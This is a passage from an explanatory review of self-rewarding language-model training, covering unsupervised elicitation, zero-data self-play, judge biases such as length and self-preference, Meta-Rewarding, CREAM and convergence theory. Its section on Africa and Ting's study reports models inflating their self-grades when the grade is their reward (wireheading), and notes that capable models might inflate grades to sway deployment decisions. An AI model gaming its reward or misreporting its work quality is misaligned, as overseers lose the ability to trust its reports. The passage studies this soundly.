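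#### How the labels compare with human supervision

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources and measured the models' accuracy on new examples. The reference labels were the benchmarks' correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they came from crowdworkers.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
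| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Only the Alpaca row concerns preferences. ICM leads there by 2.5 points on 933 test pairs, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Each training pair was labeled by one crowdworker, while the test used the majority label of four, so the human labels may have done worse partly because of noise that more annotators would have reduced. The result supports the claim that ICM can match ordinary crowdsourced labels, but not that it beats careful ones.

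The blog task shows why a developer might want to avoid human labels. Human annotators were correct about 60% of the time, but the pretrained model contained enough information to reach about 80% accuracy. Training it to copy the annotators would have taught it their mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM at a larger scale. They described the task in one sentence, used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 answer pairs, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then used this reward model to train a chat assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants, so the comparison does not show directly which one people would prefer.

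Direct tests of the reward models were less favourable to ICM. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, 5,000 ICM labels were slightly better than 5,000 human labels, but for Claude 4 Sonnet the human labels were better on average. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM beat 512 human labels by 6% with Sonnet and 15.2% with Haiku. It is therefore most useful where good labels are scarce, and developers still gain something from collecting thousands of human labels if they can, even with a strong model.

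#### Where the method fails

ICM can find only concepts that stand out to the pretrained model. To show this, the researchers built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and counted that poem as better. The instructions asked which poem was better but did not mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. Agreement among the labels could not reveal this arbitrary preference, because the model had no reason to associate it with good poetry.

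Someone has to state a preference of this kind. Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with Constitutional AI, with people writing the principles and ICM labeling which answers follow them. They add that people must still check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

ICM comes closest to removing preference labels, although it still needs unlabelled examples, a task description and a consistency rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, treats the pretrained model as a source of prior knowledge and describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. ICM could replace the human rankings that start a self-rewarding run. But the Claude experiment used a fixed reward model, so it does not show what would happen if the assistant kept grading its own answers over many rounds.

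### What "zero data" means

Some methods remove the questions as well as the answers. The name "zero data" refers only to the task examples, since the model still learned from a large body of human text during pretraining.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) starts with a pretrained model that proposes its own programming tasks. Suppose it writes the input [3, 1, 2] and a program that sorts a list and removes the smallest number. A code executor runs the program and returns [2, 3]. The model can then practise predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, or working out the program from examples. The executor also checks that the program runs, avoids unsafe operations and gives the same output each time.

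Absolute Zero uses an external reward from a code executor, so it is not self-rewarding in the strict sense. If the model predicts [1, 2] and the executor returns a different output, the model receives no reward, however confident it is. Absolute Zero needs no preference labels, because whether a prediction is correct does not depend on anyone's preferences.

R-Zero has no executor. It starts with one model in two roles, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. A majority vote among the solver's answers supplies the label, as in TTRL. He and colleagues explain that the challenger's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, and that repetition lowers it. This keeps the questions near the limit of the solver's ability.

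Later work put some human data back into this loop. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the challenger reads a few human-written examples before it writes new tasks, and the solver trains on both human and synthetic tasks of medium difficulty.

### From correct answers to preferred ones

Methods that work when answers can be checked may not work for preferences. Running code or taking a majority vote cannot establish which of two condolence letters is kinder. Training on mathematics might still improve a model's general conversation, but two groups that tested this with R-Zero got different results.

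*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied R-Zero to Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.42% to 14.92%, but the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.94% to 8.04%. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero raised the same model's AlpacaEval score from 12.93 to 18.37. The two papers report different scores for the untrained model, so their tests were not the same, and the conflict remains unresolved. Even in *J-Zero*'s more favourable experiment, the average gain was 2.31 points on open-ended tasks, compared with 4.32 on tasks with checkable answers.

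#### G-Zero: preferring answers written with a hint

G-Zero tries to extend self-play to open-ended requests without using a judge. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a hint. Another, the generator, answers the request once without the hint and once with it. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it might do as well without hints.

The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the generator's view of its unaided answer. If that answer $a$ has $T$ tokens, the reward for a request $q$ and hint $h$ is

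$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right],$$

less penalties for long hints and repeated requests. It is large when the hint makes the original answer much less probable. But a change is not necessarily an improvement. Advice to mention relevant work experience might improve a job application, while advice to write it in rhyme might produce an even larger $\delta$. The procedure drops the half of the pairs with the largest $\delta$, partly because such hints can pull the generator too far from its usual answers. It has no direct check that the remaining hints help.

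After two rounds of G-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base had improved on instruction-following and mathematics, but its AlpacaEval score had fallen from 8.94% to 8.47%. The score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, rose from 24.12% to 27.86%. Earlier human feedback may have helped the Llama model improve, but the two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot confirm that. Still, the results offer no evidence that G-Zero can make a pretrained model better at conversation.

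#### J-Zero: starting with a trained judge

J-Zero improves a pretrained model's chat performance. It adds a judge to the challenger and solver and keeps training all three. The judge learns from two kinds of answer pair. In the first, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. In the second, an answer that the models built by splitting the task into parts counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

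These assumptions were not equally reliable. Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the pairs, excluding ties. Its judgments favored the solver's answer 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. They favored the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, so by this measure most of those labels were backwards. The rate for assembled answers passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70–80%.

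Chu and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval score from 6.22 to 28.56, which they describe as improvement without external data or human feedback. But their judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers attribute its preference data to "human-AI synergy", so human preferences probably influenced the training through the judge.

On three open-ended benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 9.58. Training with the starting judge frozen raised the average to 16.37, about 60% of the total gain. Updating the judge on self-made pairs instead raised it to 20.81. That is a substantial further improvement without new labels, but J-Zero was not tested with a judge that had never seen preference data.

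### Where the human input goes

The table applies the tests to each method as its developers used it. None of them passes the test of no human information.

| Method | New human labels during self-training? | Preference labels at any stage? | Main human input that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding recipe | No | Yes, in the seed data and the prompt-writing model | Demonstrations, rankings and grading instructions |
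| Constitutional AI | None for harmlessness | Yes, for helpfulness | Principles, prompts and worked examples |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | No | Yes, through the instruction-tuned models | User prompts and a rule for making worse answers |
| Unsupervised elicitation | No | None in training | Pretraining text, unlabelled examples, a task description and a consistency rule |
| Absolute Zero | No | None beyond whatever pretraining contained | Pretraining text, task formats and the code executor |
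| R-Zero from a pretrained model | No | None beyond whatever pretraining contained | Pretraining text, instructions for writing tasks and the voting rule |
| G-Zero from a pretrained model | No | None beyond whatever pretraining contained | Pretraining text, a description of realistic requests and filtering rules |
| J-Zero | No | Probably, through the starting judge | The judge's earlier training and rules for ordering answers |

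Wen and colleagues' Claude assistant is the best evidence here that a developer can train a chat model without preference labels. This approach worked for broad qualities covered at length in pretraining text. Other preferences still need a label, a principle or an instruction.

Developers can also remove human labels from training but still use them in testing. On Alpaca, ICM removed the need for 2,048 human training labels, one per pair. To test the result, the researchers used four human labels for each of 933 test pairs, or 3,732 in total. Bai and colleagues likewise used 18,409 crowdworker comparisons to evaluate their models. Developers can replace the human graders with another language model, as the G-Zero researchers did for AlpacaEval, but they then have to establish that the model agrees with people.

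## What errors enter when a model grades its own answers?

When the judge ranks the worse of two answers higher, DPO trains the model to prefer it, as in the earlier example about the blue sky. The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round, so a grading error can affect both those answers and their grades.

### How a wrong grade spreads

A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time, close to the founding run's agreement with human rankings, reverses about 200 of every 1,000 pairs. The harm depends on which pairs it reverses.

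The pairs might come in ten kinds, with 100 of each. In one kind the two answers differ mainly in accuracy, in another mainly in clarity, and so on. If the errors are random, each kind has about 80 correct pairs and 20 reversed ones. At the start of training, every pair has about the same effect on the model, so the reversed pairs cancel 20 of the correct ones and leave the effect of 60 correct pairs. The model learns more slowly, but it still learns the right preference for every kind.

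Now suppose the judge is always right about eight kinds of pair and always wrong about the other two. One of those two might pair a short, correct answer with a long one that contains a mistake. The judge's overall accuracy is still 80%, but for those two kinds the model trains on 200 reversed pairs and no correct ones, so it learns the opposite of what it should. Adding more pairs of the same kinds only reinforces the mistake. The original recipe averages three gradings, but this cannot remove a bias that all three share.

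The judge can make more errors in the next round even if its rule stays the same. Training has made long, flawed answers more common, so they may be paired with short, correct ones in 30% of pairs instead of 20%, which lowers the judge's accuracy to 70%. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large sample adds to the problem, because the top scores tend to go to answers the judge overrates.

### Long answers and DICE's length correction

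Chen, Liu and colleagues measured a bias toward longer answers in DICE, which grades answers with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. In the first round with Zephyr-7B, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from human annotators' preference for longer answers. But preferred and rejected answers had nearly equal lengths in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr's preference training, so the labels may not fully explain the bias.

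The formula for the reward may be another cause. The implicit reward is the sum of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over all the tokens in an answer. When $\pi_\theta$ generates the answer, the expected value of each term is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to get a higher total, regardless of their content.

DICE subtracts $\alpha |y|$ from this reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. It searches for an $\alpha$ that gives preferred and rejected answers about the same average length. With $\alpha = 0.023$, the difference in average length fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The table shows Zephyr's results on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of training only on pairs it made itself.

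| Length penalty $\alpha$ | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

Before this round, the length-corrected rate was 12.69%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the penalty. Doubling the penalty made answers much shorter and removed most of the benefit. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the correction in both of DICE's rounds. It balances average lengths but does not separate necessary explanation from padding. A short, wrong answer can still score higher than a longer, correct one.

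Answers have also grown longer in more recent runs of the original self-judging loop. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the loop for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average answer length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,324 to 1,882. The length-corrected win rate also rose, from 8.73% to 19.92%.

### Preference for the model's own style

It is harder to measure whether a model favours its own answers, since a strong model may often choose them simply because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of about equal quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured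 how often each judge chose its own answer in such pairs and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between other models' answers.

More capable models were often no less biased, and some of the best at telling good answers from bad ones still strongly favoured their own. Asking the judge to compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

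"Equal quality" here is based on scores from two language models, and those scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. As a check, three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, with an emphasis on close cases. Their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Some of the measured bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality that the two models missed.

This result does not carry over directly to the original method, where the same model writes all four candidate answers. A general preference for its own work would raise all four scores and leave their order unchanged. Errors would arise if the model also favoured its most typical answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this plausible, as it found that response style and the judge's later training both influence self-preference. The risk is more direct when a model compares its own answers with those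 of an earlier version, as some newer methods do.

### Bunched scores and Meta-Rewarding

A five-point scale makes it hard to tell good answers apart. Once most of them score 4 or 5, many pairs tie, and the order within many others is random. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that such coarse scores may explain why the self-judging loop helped their Llama 3 model only a little.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge during the training rounds. The model samples seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of judgments of the answer with the most varied scores and deciding which judgment in each pair follows the rubric better. It compares each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for the judgment that comes first. The most and least successful judgments form a preference pair, and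 DPO trains the model on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the grading examples from the first self-rewarding run, then ran four rounds, training the judge only in the first two. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. They also ran the loop without judge training. Both runs controlled length by preferring the shortest of the top-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the low-scoring ones. The run without judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge accounts for about four points of the gain.

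The evidence that the judge became more accurate is weaker. It agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of 170 answer pairs before the first round and 57.4% after the fourth, with a standard error of nearly four points on each figure. The original Llama model, before any fine-tuning on grading examples, had agreed on 56.0%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

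Judge training also made the bunching worse. The meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time in the second, so the training mostly rewarded giving higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 over those two rounds. It also began to give scores such as 4.75, although the rubric allowed only whole numbers, and this restored some of its ability to separate answers.

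The meta-judge's preference for whichever judgment came first also grew. When two judgments had the same score, it chose the first 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second. The researchers say this bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

### When the grade is the reward

Meta-Rewarding trains the model on its own judgments, so it can earn reward by changing how it grades. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies the extreme case, where the grade a model gives itself is its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task being measured.

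#### The lemma

Africa and Ting use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of the world. In state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$. The state may change, and the agent receives an observation $o$. The designer wants a high intended reward $R^*(s)$, but the agent receives an implemented reward $\tilde R(o)$, which depends only on the observation. An ordinary task action affects the observation only by changing the state, whereas a wireheading action $a_w$ changes the observation directly.

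The lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that $a_w$ is always available and always has an expected reward of 1. Every task action has an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, with each later step's reward discounted by a further factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Then, for every task action $a$,

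$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1-r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

Choosing $a_w$ at every step earns $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total. A task action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, so wireheading earns at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ more. With $r_{\text{task}}=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.9$, for example, wireheading earns 10 and a task action earns at most 9.8.

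In the version for language models, which Africa and Ting call a self-grading decision process, the state $s$ is the prompt and the conversation so far. An action is a pair $(y,g)$ of an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. The intended reward is the answer's true quality $R^*(s,y)$, but the reward the model receives is $g$. If its answer deserves 0.6, the model receives 0.6 for grading it honestly but 1 for giving it the top grade.

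The lemma describes the best strategy under these rules, but does not prove that training will find it. Nonsense with a top grade earns the same reward as a good answer with a top grade, so the reward does not favor better answers.

#### The experiments

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three conditions:

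- **Control:** the model only answers, and the reward is an external score.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

The last two conditions used the same self-grading prompts, so a difference in their results shows the effect of connecting the grade to the reward. Each run lasted 500 updates and cycled through 100 examples. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an output more likely when its reward is above the recent average. In both self-grading conditions, it updated the model on the grade as well as the answer.

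The effect was largest for summaries. In Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in Selfgrade. Disconnecting the grade from the reward, as in Honest, reduced it to about 0.55.

Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scoring method. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. A self-grade well above the ROUGE score therefore doesn't always mean the model is overconfident. The comparison between Selfgrade and Honest is more reliable because both used the same measure.

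Inflation was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. In Selfgrade, it was about 0.20 for film reviews. In Honest, it was near zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the problems right, which fits the point that an answer with a top grade need not be bad.

These were small models with a very simple way to cheat. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades to influence a decision about deployment, even if the grade is disconnected from the reward. Their experiment did not test this.

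The original recipe does not meet the lemma's conditions. It uses only the order of the grades, so adding a point to every grade would not benefit the model, and DPO does not train on the text of the judgments. An answer can still rank higher for features that the judge overrates, such as length. Meta-Rewarding is closer to the lemma's setting because it trains on judgments, although its reward is the meta-judge's choice rather than the grade itself.

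### Close calls and CREAM

Even an unbiased judge will make mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, and DPO trains on those pairs with the same confidence as on clear ones. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces this confidence by checking whether successive models agree. The current model and the previous one each rank the same five answers to a prompt, using an implicit reward like DICE's. Kendall's $\tau$ then measures how well the rankings agree. It is the number of answer pairs that both models put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five answers form ten pairs, so agreement on eight gives $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

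The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts, or 0.8 if every prompt is like this one. Training then combines the loss for each pair with the loss for the same pair reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w).$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=C$. With $C=0.8$, training stops raising confidence in the preferred answer at 80%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps raising it. But the published algorithm uses one value of $C$ for the whole round, so it softens every label equally, whether or not the label is doubtful.

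A value of $C$ below 0.5 gives more weight to the reversed order than to the original. In an appendix, Wang, He and colleagues report an average of 0.39 for CREAM's first round and consider it acceptable. Their main results, however, list 0.73 for the same comparison of models.

Llama 3 was trained for five rounds after supervised fine-tuning and tested on five benchmarks of science, common sense and school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy.

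| DPO rounds completed | Self-rewarding without CREAM | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

CREAM mainly prevented the later decline. It raised scores by at most 3.4 points, and they stopped improving after the third round. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds without CREAM and rose to 50.51% with it. When a separate reward model and the benchmarks' labels ranked the answers instead, Llama 2 reached 59.35%. Better labels therefore helped the weaker model far more than softening the model's own labels did.

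### Keeping chosen and rejected answers apart

As a model improves, its best and worst answers to a prompt can become so similar that there is little left to learn from comparing them. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds of the original loop. The DPO gradient explains why this slows training:

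$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta))\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right].$$

If the model's internal representations of the two answers are nearly the same, the two gradients in the brackets almost cancel. A judge is also most likely to rank such close pairs in the wrong order, so the useful signal shrinks as the labels get worse.

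Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes answers from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all, which may come from either model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
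2. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above its own best, that answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer stays the same, and DPO trains the current model again on the revised pairs.

Each round of their method trains two models, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, the length-corrected win rate was 27.94%, against 19.92% for the original. With the older rejected answers but not the future model, the win rate was 25.73% after four rounds, so the older answers account for most of the gain. The advantage was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B (38.70% against 35.57%) and almost disappeared for a 3-billion-parameter model (3.41% against 3.37%).

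The method works best if the initial model's answers are actually worse than the later models' answers. Suppose the initial model admitted uncertainty and later models learned to guess confidently. If the judge favours confidence, the older answers will be clear examples to reject, and training will push the model further towards confident guessing. A wide gap between answers strengthens the training signal even when the label is wrong.

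### Does agreement show that the judge is right?

None of these remedies verifies the judge's accuracy. CREAM comes closest, but agreement between two models is evidence of accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of pairs, and about 94% of those shared verdicts are correct. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, but only 80% of their shared verdicts are correct.

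Successive models are likely to share many errors, because each learned from the previous one's labels. CREAM's consistency rate reached 0.92 in the second round, but Wang, He and colleagues report that its ranking accuracy did not exceed 70%. If both models were right on 70% of pairs and agreed on 92%, they would both be right on 66% and both wrong on 26%, so they would be wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs they agreed on.

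The other methods provide no stronger guarantee. DICE corrects for length, Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge shares the judge's parameters, and Temporal Self-Rewarding still takes its scores from the model being trained.

An outside judge can expose errors that the model repeats, but it may have its own biases. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, a 6-billion-parameter outside judge did about as well as self-judging, and a 13-billion-parameter one did clearly better. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, a 34-billion-parameter outside reward model did worse than the model's own judgments after one round (24.63% against 27.85%). The researchers suspect it favoured long answers.

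## What has been proved about convergence?

If a judge repeats its mistakes in every round, it matters where the rounds are heading. Researchers use "convergence" for three different claims about this kind of training:

- The optimiser reaches the optimum of its objective. Given a loss and some data, training finds the best available model or comes close to it.
- The sequence of models settles. Later rounds change the model less and less, and the models approach a limit.
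- The limit is what people prefer.

The last claim does not follow from the other two. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Turkey, answers "Istanbul" 55% of the time and "Ankara" 45% of the time. Training could optimise perfectly in every round and settle on a model that always answers "Istanbul".

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) works out how many samples one round of training needs to come close to its target. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient steps approach the best value of a fixed objective. The main theorem of *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concerns repeated rounds, but it bounds how confident the model becomes and does not directly show that successive models approach each other. None of these theorems establishes that people would prefer the result, and none covers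 the self-judging loop of Yuan and colleagues.

### Sharpening in a single round

Without outside information, any gain must come from better use of what the model already contains. Huang and colleagues trace part of that gain to a computational difficulty. It is easy to compute the probability that a language model assigns to a given answer, but finding the model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

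Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable full answer. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. After "The" it has two equally likely continuations, so each full answer has probability 0.3. After "A" it has only one, so that answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces one of the less probable answers.

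Sharpening moves probability onto the answers a model already favours. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse, an answer's reward is $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, its log-probability under the starting model. Let $y^*(x)$ be that model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

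With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the trained model must put at least 80% of its probability on the starting model's favourite answer, for at least 90% of prompts. Anything above 50% is enough for greedy decoding to return that answer, because each of its tokens then also has probability above 50% given the ones before, so greedy decoding picks every one of them.

#### The coverage condition

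The number of samples needed depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

For a single prompt, the fraction is the average number of samples it takes for the favourite answer to appear. If that answer has probability 0.05 on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 20.

The simplest algorithm in the paper samples $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. Huang and colleagues prove that it produces a sharpened model with a total number of samples of order

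$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. If $C_{\text{cov}}=20$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the theorem asks for about 460 answers per prompt, ignoring an unspecified constant. They also prove a lower bound. On some hard problems, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. A different loss function cannot get round that worst case.

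The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains a model able to reproduce the best-of-$N$ answers, and that fine-tuning finds the best model in $\Pi$ exactly. It therefore measures how much data a perfect optimiser would need, and leaves open whether gradient descent on a real network would find that model.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement-learning version with a KL penalty, which they implement with a loss similar to DPO's. It needs only two answers per prompt but adds a margin condition: the most probable answer must be more probable than every other answer by some fixed ratio. When two answers are almost equally probable, their rewards are almost equal, so training must be very precise to separate them. Best-of-$N$ selection avoids this problem because it picks the more probable answer whenever both are sampled, however small the difference.

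Active exploration can reduce the need for coverage. A variant of the reinforcement-learning method adds a bonus for trying answers that the starting model would rarely sample. Linear softmax models have log-probabilities that are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a normalising term. For these models, the number of samples the variant needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas best-of-$N$ sampling can need exponentially many.

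Coverage is a demanding condition for long answers. If no token ever has a probability above 0.9, a 400-token answer has a probability of at most $0.9^{400}$, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least $2\times10^{18}$. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their theorems that need much less coverage because they accept answers almost as probable as the most probable one. On their tasks, they found that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer. This doesn't show that $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small, because it depends on the single most probable text, and many different texts can contain the same correct answer.

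#### Are the favourite answers any good?

The theory assumes that a model's most probable answers are worth finding, and Huang and colleagues tested this on several reasoning and knowledge tasks. Taking the most probable of 50 answers was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding in many but not all cases.

They then fine-tuned models on the selected answers. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19.2% on MATH, a set of difficult math problems, and by 1.8% on GSM8K, compared with greedy decoding from the original model. These figures probably overstate the typical benefit, because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

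Selecting from more samples sometimes produced a worse answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was too weak for its probabilities to identify good answers reliably. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the selection favoured short answers, which have fewer tokens to lower their probability but leave out useful reasoning. An answer's probability is therefore only a proxy for its quality, and stronger sharpening can do more harm when the proxy is poor.

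### What happens when the round repeats

Huang and colleagues analyse one round, with the starting model's probabilities as a fixed reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* updates the reward along with the model. In round $t$, the reward is $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_t$ is also the reference model. The training algorithm samples two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to each prompt and minimises the average of

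$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}-\left[\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y'\mid x)\right]\right)^2.$$

The square brackets contain the difference between the two rewards. The loss is zero for every possible pair only if $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)-(1+\beta)\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. Solving for the new model gives

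$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

An exact update therefore raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. (The paper's statement of the objective gives the KL penalty a weight of $1/\beta$, but its loss and its proof correspond to a weight of $\beta$, as here.)

With $\beta=1$, the power is 2, so each round squares the odds between any two answers. The odds of "Istanbul" against "Ankara" start at 1.22 to 1 and grow to 1.49, 2.23, 4.98 and 24.8.

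| Rounds completed | Probability of "Istanbul" (wrong) | Probability of "Ankara" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

In this example, the models settle on the wrong answer. The answer that starts out more likely stays more likely, because raising two probabilities to the same positive power leaves the larger one larger. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the same four rounds would raise "Ankara" from 0.55 to 0.96. An exact tie would stay at 50–50.

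A smaller $\beta$ speeds this up. With $\beta=0.1$, a single round raises the probability of "Istanbul" from 0.55 to 0.90. With $\beta=0.01$, it lowers the probability of "Ankara" to less than two in a billion.

The KL penalty does not stop the drift, because the reference model is replaced in every round. If the penalty were always measured from the starting model, the exact update would be $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0\,\pi_t^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=2$, the models would approach $\pi_0^2$, rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of "Istanbul" would then level off at about 0.60, leaving "Ankara" with about 0.40.

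Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and the model initially gives the likelier one a probability of 0.55 on every prompt. If the likelier answer is correct on 70% of prompts, sampled answers are correct 52% of the time at first and 68% after four rounds with $\beta=1$. Accuracy approaches 70% but cannot exceed it. It rises because the model answers more consistently on prompts where the correct answer was already likelier, while on the other 30% of prompts the model gets steadily worse.

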